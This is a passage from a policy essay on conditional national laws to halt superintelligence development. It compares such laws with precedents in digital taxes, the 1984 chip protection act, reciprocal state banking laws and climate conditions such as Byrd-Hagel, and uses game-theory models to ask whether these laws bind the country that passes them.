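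The United States had threatened tariffs on all five European countries over their taxes. Later that month the six governments reached a truce. The Europeans could keep collecting the taxes until the treaty took effect or until the end of 2023, whichever came first. Companies would get a credit for anything they had paid beyond what Pillar One would have charged, and the United States dropped the tariffs. The governments later extended the truce to June 2024.

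The OECD published the treaty's text in October 2023 (*Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges*, 2023). The treaty would ban new digital services taxes and require countries to remove a list of existing ones. Countries could not yet sign it because Brazil, Colombia and India disagreed with parts of the text, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention*. International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals* reported that at a later stage only one member still objected, over a related set of rules on pricing.

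Even without that dispute, the United States could have blocked the treaty. OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* explains that the treaty needs ratification by 30 states that together hold at least 600 of 1,000 points. Each country's points reflect how many of the affected companies have their parent there. By most counts the United States has nearly half the points, so the other countries can't reach 600 without it. American ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

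The Europeans had thus promised to drop their taxes on a condition that 34 American senators could block. The United States had a good reason to want a veto, since the treaty would let other countries tax American companies' profits. But the veto also let the country that the taxes were meant to pressure block the treaty that would replace them. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States, and the treaty is still not in force.

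Canada's digital services tax lasted a year. Its first payments were due on 30 June 2025 and covered revenue back to 2022, according to Orbitax's *Canada Rescinding Digital Services Tax to Advance Trade Negotiations with U.S* (2025). On 27 June, Trump called off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. On the evening of 29 June, Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) announced that the government would rescind it. In return, the talks resumed with the aim of a trade deal by 21 July, as Reuters (2025) reported, but no deal was reached by that date.

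All five European taxes were still in force when Canada gave up its own. American pressure on them has continued, so anyone who cites one as a working precedent should check its current status.

The digital taxes probably helped produce the 2021 agreement, because they gave the United States something to gain from negotiating. But they worked as a threat that would be lifted in exchange for a treaty, and the United States could make a bigger threat, which was tariffs. Any other country that uses a halt law as leverage could face the same response. If Britain or the EU refused AI services from countries without a ban, the refusal would fall mainly on American companies, and the United States could answer with tariffs again. The Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs did not affect section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the law behind the tariff threats over digital taxes.

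### A law that other countries copied

Congress had more success with computer chips. In the early 1980s a company could copy a rival's chip layer by layer for a small fraction of the design's cost, and patent and copyright law offered little protection. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of November 1984 gave the owner of a chip's layout ten years of exclusive rights. No treaty obliged the United States to give foreign designers the same rights, so Congress set conditions for granting them.

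A country could qualify in two stages, which US Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products* sets out:

- The President could grant its designers protection indefinitely if their country protected American designs, either as it protected its own or on "substantially the same basis" as the American Act.

- Until then, the Secretary of Commerce could grant interim protection if the country was making "good faith efforts and reasonable progress" toward such a law or a treaty. Its companies also had to refrain from piracy, and the order had to serve the purposes of the Act.

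The power to grant interim protection was due to expire after three years, so other governments had a reason to hurry, and most did. Japan promulgated its *Act on the Circuit Layout of a Semiconductor Integrated Circuits* on 31 May 1985, less than seven months after the American law. The European Commission proposed a directive that December, and the member states' ministers adopted it in December 1986. Its deadline for national laws was 7 November 1987, just as the American interim protection was due to run out. Britain's *Semiconductor Products (Protection of Topography) Regulations 1987* came into force that day. Greece was slower, and in May 1990 the Commission was still threatening to take it to court.

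By February 1987 sixteen countries had interim protection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing record *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987): the twelve members of the European Community, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Australia. Switzerland, Finland and Austria joined them later. In 1984 only the United States had a specific law to protect chips, but by 1994 all of these nineteen countries had one, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Extension of Existing Interim Orders Granting Protection* (1994).

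The Patent and Trademark Office ran the scheme, so its praise for the results is not neutral. But even a critic of the scheme, Hoeren, wrote in *Chip Protection in Europe* that the American provisions led to "a legislative race against time in all parts of the world". He objected that the method used foreign chip makers to pressure their governments to change the law. It also broke with the long-standing practice of protecting inventors whatever their nationality.

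It is harder to know whether those countries would have passed such laws anyway. Japan and several European countries had chip makers that gained from protection at home as well as in America. Japanese owners received 481 of the 1,263 registrations that the US Copyright Office issued in 1985. The American law probably sped up laws that these governments had their own reasons to pass. The head of the Copyright Office told the Senate that India and Brazil, which hoped to build chip industries, were the most difficult countries in the talks on a chip treaty.

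Those talks produced a treaty in 1989 that satisfied neither the United States nor Japan, and by 1994 no developed country had signed it. The binding international rule came instead in a section of the world trade agreement that governments adopted in December 1993. By then most of the chip-making countries had passed their own laws. Supporters of a halt law hope for the same order, with national laws first and a binding international rule later.

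Several features of the 1984 Act would suit a halt law. Interim protection rewarded a government for making progress, so a willing country did not lose access while its parliament debated. The export rule in the Senate's data center bill has no such stage. The orders were also temporary, and an official had to review each country again. The deadline seems to have worked even though it was not firm. Senator Patrick Leahy proposed an extension in February 1987, and Congress extended the power that year and again in 1991, but Britain still met the original date.

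The Act also gave the United States some influence over how other countries applied their laws. When American applications in Japan seemed likely to be delayed, the Patent and Trademark Office contacted the Japanese embassy. Donald Quigg, the office's head, told the Senate that the problem disappeared "almost immediately".

The Act also had a loophole. A foreign company could get protection without any action by its government if it sold the chip first in the United States or transferred the American rights to an American owner. The Copyright Office had wanted to accept only transfers of worldwide rights, but it dropped that requirement after complaints. It then warned the Senate that foreign governments would have less reason to seek protection. A halt law would have the same weakness if a company could escape an export ban by opening an American subsidiary.

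### Banks that could not cross state lines

Reciprocal laws among American states spread more slowly. A 1956 federal law stopped bank holding companies from buying a bank in another state unless that state's statutes specifically allowed it, and no state passed such a statute for two decades.

In the mid-1970s, Maine became the first state to pass a law allowing outside companies to buy its banks, but only if their home states gave Maine companies the same right. The law applied from 1978. According to the New York Fed's *The Benefits of Branching*, it had no effect at first because no other state allowed such purchases. That changed in 1982, when Alaska, Massachusetts and New York passed laws of their own.

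Then the laws spread quickly. Fifteen states allowed some interstate banking in March 1984, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Banking without Interstate Barriers* (1984). In April 1985, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker (1985) counted eighteen, with twelve more considering it. By January 1987 there were 37, according to *Current Status of Interstate Banking* by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The New York Fed says the states loosened their rules over a fifteen-year period that began with Maine in 1978.

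Maine's offer was genuine but small, since few outside banks needed to own a bank in a state of about a million people, so it is hard to credit the later spread of such laws to its example. The version that caught on was regional. Massachusetts, for instance, admitted companies only from the other New England states, and fourteen of Volcker's eighteen states had laws of this kind. A regional law let mid-sized banks merge with their neighbors and kept out the giant New York banks, which many local bankers feared. New York itself had offered entry to banks from any state that would admit New York banks.

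By March 1984, Maine admitted banks from any state unconditionally, without waiting for the rest of the country to reciprocate. Its legislators had presumably concluded that outside money was worth having even if Maine banks got nothing in exchange. A country with a dormant halt law might likewise drop its condition if its people came to think that a ban was worth having even if other countries did not adopt one.

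Nine of the 28 regional laws that existed by January 1987 set a date when they would open to the whole country, such as December 1987 in Utah and October 1988 in Michigan. Legislators could therefore start with the partners they trusted and widen the arrangement without another vote.

According to an FDIC table, 27 of the 28 laws also had an "anti-leapfrogging" rule, which stops an outsider from buying a bank in one member state and using it to enter the others. A halt law that restricts chip exports needs the same protection, because a laboratory in a country without a ban could otherwise rent chips in a country that has one.

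### What a halt law could offer

To benefit from the chip law and the banking laws, other governments had to do something that part of their own industry already wanted. The first mover also lost little. American chip makers lost almost nothing when a Japanese design received protection, and Maine gave up nothing while its law had no effect. By contrast, countries with digital taxes offered only to remove a burden that the taxes themselves had created.

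A halt law has three things it might offer on better terms:

- **AI chips.** The United States could promise a steady supply to countries that adopt a ban. The offer is worth less than it looks to a country with a leading laboratory, because the ban would rule out the training runs for which that laboratory most wants the chips. The country would still want them to run existing systems. But if it later broke its ban, it would have a larger stock of chips to do it with.

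- **AI services.** Companies in a halting country could sell access to existing systems, perhaps at reduced prices, and keep the computers at home. They could cut off a country that broke its ban the same day. Under the 1984 Act, designs registered under an interim order kept their protection after the order ended. Chips already shipped would stay with the buyer in much the same way, and a service would not.

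- **Customers.** A large market could admit AI services only from countries with a ban. This would appeal to companies in Britain or the UAE. It would appeal to Chinese companies too, but Congress, which voted in 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business, would be reluctant to open the market to them.

A country with no advanced laboratory should find all of this attractive, since it gives up very little by passing a ban. Recruiting such countries would not stop a race, though it would leave fewer places for a laboratory to move to. An American clause could combine the interim stage of the 1984 Act with the banking laws' rule against leapfrogging:

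> "(1) The Secretary of Commerce may permit exports of advanced AI chips to a country without an equivalent prohibition if its government has published a draft of one and is making reasonable progress toward enacting it.
>
> (2) A permission lasts for one year. The Secretary may renew it once, and shall end it if progress stops.
>
> (3) No person who receives chips under this section may transfer them to, or operate them for, a person based in a country to which this Act forbids exports."

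Subsection (2) limits the total to two years, because a government that wanted chips but not a ban could otherwise publish a draft and debate it indefinitely. The words "operate them for" are meant to cover a laboratory that uses the chips over the internet.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The main difficulty is China, where no industry wants a ban on superintelligence the way Japanese chip makers wanted their designs protected or New England bankers wanted to merge. The Chinese government treats AI as a strategic priority. It has been working to replace American chips with Chinese ones, so an offer to supply American chips may lose value every year.

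That argument assumes that the Chinese leadership sees a halt only as a sacrifice. If Chinese officials fear losing control of a superintelligence, they have their own reason to stop, and an offer of chips or customers could lead them to decide sooner, as the 1984 Act did in Japan. Xi's remarks in July 2026 on keeping AI under human control are consistent with that fear, but also with a plan to race carefully. The United States could test which is true by making the offer, at fairly little risk provided that it ships no chips before China acts.

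How much the United States would give up by going first also depends on which part of the law is conditional. A plain ban would sacrifice its companies' lead, and the banking and chip cases don't show a legislature giving up that much in the hope that others would follow. A trigger clause like Maine's requires no sacrifice at first, but it could wait as long as Maine's for a partner. A reciprocal export condition lies in between. Chip makers would lose some sales, but other governments would have something to gain or lose.

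The other problem is that countries respond slowly. Japan was the fastest to respond to the 1984 Act, and it took more than six months, roughly the lead that Scher and colleagues think the United States would use up by pausing alone. The European Community took three years. An American government that wanted to use trade to win partners would therefore do better to pass the export condition well before any ban, while its laboratories are still working and other countries still want what it sells.

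## Conditions that work as refusals

The 1984 chip law worked because Japan and Europe could meet its conditions and had reasons to. A legislator can also set a condition that other countries almost certainly won't meet, and so defeat a measure without voting against it. The two kinds of condition can look the same on paper. In 1997, for example, US senators who wanted a stronger climate treaty voted for the same text as senators who wanted no treaty.

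### Ninety-five votes to nil

Under a 1992 UN convention, developed countries agreed to try to bring their greenhouse gas emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. Most were going to miss that goal, so in Berlin in 1995 governments agreed to negotiate binding limits for the developed countries, which are listed in the convention's Annex I. They also agreed that the negotiations would add no new commitments for developing countries. The talks were due to finish at Kyoto in December 1997.

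Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote Senate Resolution 98 in response. The text that the U.S. Senate adopted on 25 July 1997 advised against signing any agreement, at Kyoto "or thereafter", that would do either of two things:

- bind the Annex I countries to "new commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions", unless it also bound developing countries to "new specific scheduled commitments" of the same kind "within the same compliance period"
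- "result in serious harm to the economy of the United States"

The resolution expressed only "the sense of the Senate" and had no legal force, so President Clinton could still sign a treaty that didn't meet its conditions. But ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and 95 senators had just voted for those conditions.

Supporters of the first condition disagreed about what it required, although it looks precise. Their debate is in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). Trent Lott, the Republican leader, thought developing nations would have to comply with the same regulations at the same time. Byrd said each country would accept binding commitments suited to its level of industry, rather than identical ones, and the first could be modest. John Kerry, a Democrat, thought a poor country might take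 five years longer than a rich one to reach its goal and still satisfy the condition. Jon Kyl, a Republican, worried that under this looser reading developing countries could accept the same timetable with limits so lax that they changed nothing.

The second condition set no numerical threshold for "serious harm" and did not specify who would judge it. Hagel cited one estimate that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by 1 percent a year, and another that the treaty would cost up to 1.5 million jobs. The administration had just abandoned its attempt to build an economic model. Hagel concluded that the treaty would "clearly" fail the test nearly five months before negotiators agreed on the size of the emissions cuts.

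### What the senators wanted

Byrd believed that people were probably changing the climate and that governments should act at once. He told the Senate he was "not out to kill the treaty", and that exempting developing countries would surely kill it. Patty Murray, a Democrat, also wanted a treaty. She voted for the resolution because she thought it would strengthen the American bargaining position, and she thought rich countries should help poorer ones with money and technology.

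Other senators who voted the same way did not want a better treaty. James Inhofe, a Republican, said he would oppose ratification regardless of what happened. Kyl presumed that many supporters shared his view that the United States should accept binding limits "under no circumstances". Before voting yes, Kerry said that some of the resolution's cosponsors "do not want any treaty".

Hagel's own position was harder to reconcile with his text. He questioned the need for the treaty and said it would certainly do harm. He also opposed any form of emissions trading, which lets a country pay for cuts elsewhere and count them as its own. Kerry argued that trading would give developing countries a reason to accept binding limits. Hagel was demanding that those countries join while rejecting one of the main ways to persuade them.

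### What happened to Kyoto

Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997, with limits only for developed countries. Hagel attended as chair of a group of senators that the resolution had recommended to monitor the talks, according to the Congressional Record's *Global Climate Change* (1998). The United States signed the protocol in November 1998, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. His administration said it would wait for "meaningful participation" by key developing countries, a vaguer condition than the Senate's.

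In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to Hagel and three other senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). These objections restated the resolution's two conditions. On 28 March he announced that the United States would not implement the protocol, a decision that Coon reports and supports in *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (2001).

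Byrd objected in a speech that May, printed in the Congressional Record as *The Future Course of the International Climate Change Negotiations* (2001), and pointed out that the Senate had never voted on Kyoto. He agreed that the protocol failed the resolution's conditions, but said Bush was wrong to abandon the talks as well. He wanted a treaty with binding limits for all the largest emitters, including China, that started light and tightened over time. Hagel told the Senate the same year that Kyoto "would not work" because it left out 134 nations, according to the Congressional Record. Byrd and Hagel had sponsored the same resolution, but Byrd was now using it to call for more negotiation and Hagel to justify the rejection.

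### A fair demand or a wrecking motion

There is a good case that the demand was fair. Senators expected China to become the largest emitter by 2015, but it overtook the United States in about 2006. A treaty that did not limit China's emissions could not have controlled global emissions for long. Byrd also read the demand as allowing China to begin with a small commitment.

The case that the Byrd-Hagel resolution was a wrecking motion rests mostly on timing. Developing countries had less than five months to accept what they had refused in Berlin, where the United States had agreed to exempt them. Later in 1997, according to the Congressional Record, a senator who supported the resolution said there was "simply no way" for the talks to satisfy its conditions. The environmentalist Burke (2001), in *Bush makes things hot for Americans*, called Hagel "a longtime leading wrecker" of American climate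 initiatives. *US says, in effect, "screw our promises, screw the planet"*, a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, treats the vote as the culmination of a corporate campaign. Opponents of Kyoto also saw the vote as an obstacle to the treaty, and welcomed it. *Seizing the High Ground*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "a shot fired across the bow" that complicated Clinton's task.

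Both accounts are partly right, because senators with different aims voted for the resolution. Byrd probably meant what he said, but the condition still worked as a refusal because no treaty could meet it by December 1997 and any president could say that the economic test had failed.

China's later pledges would not have met the first condition as written. In 2010 it promised to cut the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent from the 2005 level by 2020. The pledge was specific and had a deadline, but it was voluntary and came too late for Kyoto's first period (2008 to 2012). In 2014 China said its emissions would peak around 2030, again without a binding commitment.

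The 2015 Paris Agreement is harder to judge. Countries set their own targets under it and have no legal duty to achieve them, according to a United Nations summary. An analysis from Columbia Law School concludes that Paris meets the Byrd-Hagel test. That is a reasonable reading of the test's literal text, because Paris does not require rich countries to make cuts while exempting China. But Paris would not have satisfied Byrd in 1997, when he told the Senate that "mere promises" would not be enough.

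Later events are the best evidence about the motives of the resolution's supporters. Biniaz notes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* that the resolution influenced the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations but seemed to play no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement. In May 2017, 22 Republican senators urged Trump to leave, including Inhofe, Mitch McConnell and Mike Enzi, who had all spoken for the resolution in 1997. Enzi had called it "a treaty enhancer, not a treaty killer". The senators could fairly have argued that Paris bound China to nothing, but their letter was mainly about the legal risk to Trump's plans to undo domestic climate rules.

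### Two offers that nobody took up

Some conditions fail even though the people who set them seem to want them met. In March 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020 regardless of what other countries did, and by 30 percent if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

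The EU wrote its target of cutting emissions by 20 percent into law in 2009. If governments signed an international agreement requiring deeper cuts, the European Commission would have three months to report on what to change, but raising the target to 30 percent would still need new legislation. The Copenhagen summit that December produced only voluntary pledges. In May 2010 the Commission judged that the conditions for 30 percent were clearly not met.

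The word "comparable" was open to dispute. The United States had offered to cut emissions by 17 percent from 2005 levels, which was only about 4 percent from 1990, the year the EU used. Measured from 2005, the EU's unconditional 20 percent cut came to about 14 percent, less than the American offer. But the EU's 30 percent offer would have been about 25 percent from 2005, so the American offer fell short of it on either measure, and the Commission's judgment was defensible.

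But the Commission also found that the recession had made the 30 percent cut much cheaper, at about €81 billion a year by 2020. That was only €11 billion more than it had originally expected a 20 percent cut to cost. British, French and German ministers called for the higher target without waiting for other countries. The unmet condition was convenient for Poland, which burned a lot of coal and in 2011 blocked even a statement in support of 25 percent. The EU's emissions were about 24 percent below 1990 levels in 2019 and about 31 percent below in 2020, when the pandemic reduced them further.

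Australia's Labor government set out its conditions more exactly. In 2008 and 2009 it promised to cut emissions from 2000 levels by 5 percent by 2020 unconditionally, by up to 15 percent if other countries made a moderate agreement, and by 25 percent if they agreed to stabilize greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. The 15 percent target required developed countries together to cut emissions by 15 to 25 percent from 1990 levels, and major developing economies to make verifiable commitments.

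In February 2014 the Climate Change Authority, an independent adviser that Labor had created by law, found that the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met. It recommended a target of 15 percent, plus 4 points from surplus credits that Australia held under Kyoto. By then Labor had lost office to Tony Abbott's conservative coalition, which kept the 5 percent target. Abbott had said in November 2013 that Australia would do no more without serious binding commitments from other countries, and that he saw no evidence of any. The published conditions had not required developing countries to accept binding limits, so Abbott's test was stricter than the one Australia had announced.

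### Five questions to ask of a condition

These cases suggest five tests. They apply as well to a clause in a halt law as to a promise in a speech.

| Test | Byrd-Hagel | EU's 30 percent | Australia's 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the named states meet it in time? | Hardly, with under five months left | Yes, with much larger pledges | Yes |
| Is the standard measurable? | "Serious harm" had no figure | "Comparable" had no formula | Mostly, with numerical ranges |
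| Does anyone have a duty to decide? | No | The Commission, but only after a new agreement | An adviser reported, and ministers could ignore it |
| Does the sponsor fund or negotiate toward it? | Byrd pressed for talks; Hagel opposed emissions trading | Yes | Labor did |
| Would the sponsor support the measure if the condition were met? | Some senators said they would not | Member states disagreed | The next government did not |

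The last question is the most important and the hardest to answer in advance. Inhofe was unusual in saying openly that the condition made no difference to him. More often a reader has to infer the answer from what a politician says about the measure itself. For example, someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to accept a costly halt just because China has accepted one.

Failing one of the other tests proves less. Norton's nuclear disarmament bills fail the first, because no sponsor could expect every nuclear power to disarm soon, yet she clearly wants disarmament. A vague standard can come from hurried drafting. Vagueness and the lack of a deadline are also easy to fix, so opponents of the condition can propose an amendment with a number, a named official and a date, and see who votes against it.

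Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a condition will work, either. Australia's conditions did fairly well on the first four, but a different government had to apply them. Several elections may pass before a halt law's trigger clause is met, so a drafter should assume that an opponent will have to decide whether the condition is satisfied.

### "We will pause if China does"

Both supporters and opponents of a halt use this phrase. Some supporters are campaigning for companies to make conditional promises in public, hoping that enough promises will add up to an agreement. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to ask Demis Hassabis to say that his company would stop if the other leading developers did. Hassabis has since said something close to that. The campaigners argue that a company gives up little by making such a statement if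 its rivals refuse, and that the statement removes the excuse that nobody else is willing.

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, doubts that conditional pauses can work. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm Beijing was honoring, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies held a lead. He argues that inspectors cannot check an AI model the way they can count centrifuges. He prefers rules that benefit each country regardless of what its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorize lethal force.

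If the condition is that China freeze its laboratories at their present level, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States. China could more easily accept a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, or a common limit on computing power that its laboratories have not yet reached. An American who insists on a freeze today and refuses to discuss either alternative is probably asking for something he expects China to turn down.

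Verification is a more serious problem, though Amir may overstate it. Advocates of a halt propose to monitor chips and data centers, which are much easier to find than a model. Amir replies, in effect, that chip-making spreads, and points to the advanced processors that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made for Huawei despite American export controls. This spread is a reason to begin monitoring early, and it would also be a reason to give up on a conditional halt if Chinese factories could already supply large secret clusters.

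The slogan "we will pause if China does" fails the second and third tests because it does not specify which work would stop, whether one Chinese company that carried on would count as a breach, or who would decide. A speaker who means it can fill these gaps by proposing a limit on training runs and naming an official to judge breaches. The fourth test is whether the speaker also supports funding for inspection technology and supports talks with Beijing about limits as well as accidents. Someone who says that China can't be trusted but votes against research that would reduce the need for trust is treating the condition much as Hagel treated his.

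The fifth test is easier to apply to an American legislator than to a company. A member of Congress who would accept a halt if China joined should be able to vote now for a trigger clause that names China, because the ban would not start until China had acted. A refusal is not conclusive, because the member might distrust the official who certifies China's law or think the definition of superintelligence is too broad. Supporters of the clause should ask which change would win the member's vote, and make it. If the member raises a new objection after each change, China's participation was not the real condition for their support.

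## Whether a conditional law binds the country that passes it

Even if every member of Congress who votes for a trigger clause means it, China would have to enact its own ban relying on an American law that the next Congress could repeal. It would want to know whether that law is a commitment or cheap talk. A commitment is an arrangement that penalizes the United States for going back on its word or makes doing so impossible, while cheap talk is a statement that it can make or break without penalty.

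### The case that a law ties hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. His best-known example, from a later work, is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so the other driver has to swerve. Schelling also considered conditional commitments. The game theory paper *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) quotes his remark that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice".

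In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can show that it is serious. It can sink costs by spending money it won't get back, for example on mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands by making a commitment that voters will punish it for breaking. A halt law can do either. Hiring inspectors sinks costs, and a president who wins an election on a promise to keep the law has tied his hands.

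*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) uses the term "audience costs" for the punishment voters impose on a leader who backs down. In its model of international crises, these costs rise as a public confrontation goes on, and a rival can learn from a leader's persistence how much he cares about the dispute. If the same holds for a halt law, each year that a government publicly defends the law increases the punishment it would face for abandoning it.

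The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a democracy makes a better treaty partner than a dictatorship, even though a dictator can decide without consulting anyone. She reasoned that carrying out an agreement takes laws and money at home, and a leader who has not consulted the legislature may be unable to deliver them. Once the legislature has agreed, foreign governments know that the leader has its support, and they can read the debates to judge how firm that support is.

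Statutes also hold back officials who want to act. In the financial crisis of September 2008, congressional leaders heard that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. Huq (2012) recounts that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to beg Speaker Nancy Pelosi for legislation. He would not have needed to beg for it if officials had felt free to ignore the law in a crisis.

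On this view, a government that wants to escape a halt law has to win votes in public, close an agency and face people who have made plans around the ban. A foreign government can see these obstacles in advance, so it has grounds to rely on the law.

### The case that it only signals

The driver in Schelling's example throws away the steering wheel and cannot get it back, but a legislature can always repeal a law it has passed. On the view that a conditional law does not bind the country, the law therefore shows only what a majority wanted on the day of the vote. A rival country should consider whether that information is useful.

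Tingley (2011) notes that most bargaining models treat threats and promises as empty if the sender loses nothing by making them. In a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, one person knows a fact and another has to act on it. The further apart their interests are, the less the first person's message can convey, and beyond a certain point it conveys nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk can be credible but does not generally lead people to good outcomes.

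A promise to halt if the other side does is credible only if a country that planned to break it would have no reason to make it. If a country that intends to race would also like its rival to halt, it will make the same promise as a sincere country, and the rival learns nothing from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann recognized this problem, and Charness (2000) tested his conjecture in the laboratory in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

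Passing a law is harder than making a speech, but sometimes not much harder. A trigger clause with a condition that is unlikely to be met closes no laboratory and spends no money. Legislators who oppose a halt can therefore vote for it without risk, much as senators who wanted no climate treaty voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

Voters may not punish a broken promise either. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

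- Leaders avoid threats that leave them no way out. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which they cite, found no threat that created a commitment the threatener didn't already have.

- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

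- Voters do care about national honor, but they would do so even if the leader had threatened nothing.

- Authoritarian governments don't reason about democratic politics in the way the theory requires. People tend to see a foreign country as more united than it is.

A leader can also say that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. AI changes every month, so a president who wanted to leave a halt law would have plenty of new information to cite.

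This evidence has limits. Snyder and Borghard studied threats of force during crises and expressly left promises aside. By contrast, a survey experiment by Michael Tomz found that people disapproved of leaders who backed down, whatever their views on the policy. Years later, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* still described the existence of audience costs as disputed. A statute is also more specific than the vague warnings that leaders prefer, though the same preference could lead to a vague equivalence test in the law.

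Kenneth Schultz found, and Snyder and Borghard also report, that democratic leaders seldom make threats they can't withdraw unless the opposition party agrees with the policy. Such threats are believable because the country is united behind them. This may be the most useful finding for a halt law, since a rival would learn more from how many members of each party voted for the law than from the wording of its repeal clause.

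### The choice in numbers

How much the two views matter depends on what a country stands to gain by racing alone. Suppose the United States and China each choose to halt or to race, and both value the outcomes in the same way. If both halt, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A country that halts alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 3. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

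Let p be the probability that China halts. A plain American ban is worth 4 if China halts and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 4p. Racing is worth 3 if China halts and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The ban is better only if p is above two-thirds. A legislator who thinks China is 60 percent likely to halt should therefore vote against a plain ban, even though both countries would be best off if both halted.

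Under a trigger law that never makes a mistake, the United States halts if China halts and races if China races. If p is the probability that China halts, the law is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. The law is never worth less than racing, and the two are equal only when China is certain to race. When p is one half, the trigger law is worth 3, racing 2.5 and the plain ban 2.

Real triggers sometimes go off by mistake. Suppose that when China is racing, there is a 10 percent chance that the American ban starts anyway because an official wrongly certifies a Chinese law. The trigger law is then worth 4p + 1.8(1 − p), and it beats racing only if p is above one-sixth (about 17 percent). For any chance e of a false start, the threshold is 2e / (1 + 2e). If e is 25 percent, the threshold is one-third. If e is 100 percent, the ban always starts, so the threshold is two-thirds, the same as for a plain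 ban.

The false-start rate has to include cases in which China passes a real law and then secretly breaks it. Missed starts do less damage. If China halts and an American official fails to notice, the United States gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4.

With these payoffs, repeal isn't a serious worry, because once both countries have halted, the United States would go from 4 to 3 by repealing its ban and racing alone. But Aumann's objection to promises still applies. A country that intends to race gets 3 if the other halts and only 2 if both race, so it would want the other to believe its promise to halt. A law with an enforceable trigger is worth more than a promise here because it makes the halt follow from China's action.

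### When racing alone pays best

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If China halts, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by halting. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by halting.

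A plain ban can no longer pay for itself at any probability. Nor can a trigger law, if China's decision has nothing to do with it. At a probability of one half, the trigger law is worth 3 and racing is worth 3.5. The only reason to pass the law is to change what China does, so it is China's payoffs that matter:

| What the United States does | China gets if it halts | China gets if it races |
|---|---|---|
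| Races, with no halt law | 0 | 2 |
| Keeps a plain ban whatever happens | 4 | 5 (3 in the earlier example) |
| Keeps a trigger law | 4 | 2 |
| Repeals its trigger law once China has halted | 0 | 2 |

If the United States keeps its trigger law, China has a reason to halt, because it gets 4 instead of 2. But after China has halted, the United States could repeal the ban and get 5 instead of 4. If Chinese leaders expect a repeal, they will not halt, the ban will never take effect, and both countries will race and get 2. The United States would gain by making repeal harder for itself, which was Schelling's point about the steering wheel.

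China should halt if it thinks the chance of repeal, r, is below one half, because halting is worth 4(1 − r) and racing is worth 2. Halting is worth 2.8 if the chance of repeal is 30 percent, but only 1.6 if it is 60 percent, in which case China should race.

If the political and economic losses from repeal are greater than 1 on this scale, the difference between 5 and 4, the United States will keep its law and China can rely on it. The losses don't have to be enormous, but the temptation to repeal grows as superintelligence gets closer, so the losses needed to prevent repeal grow too.

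China can reduce the American temptation to repeal with a suspension clause of its own. If its ban lapses when the American one does, the United States can race alone only until China notices and restarts its laboratories. If the payoffs build up evenly over time, racing alone for a fraction f of the period and together for the rest is worth 5f + 2(1 − f) to the United States. That is more than the 4 from keeping the ban only if f is above two-thirds, and an American government could hardly hide a repeal for that long. But the payoffs may not build up evenly, and if the first few months decide who gets superintelligence, even a short head start could make repeal worthwhile.

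The two sets of payoffs roughly match the two fears behind conditional laws. A government that expects superintelligence to be a catastrophe whoever builds it gains nothing from racing alone, so its law needs little protection against repeal. If the government instead thinks the winner takes everything, its law needs a great deal of protection. The rival has to guess which kind of government it is dealing with, and which kind the next election will produce.

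### Promises that read each other

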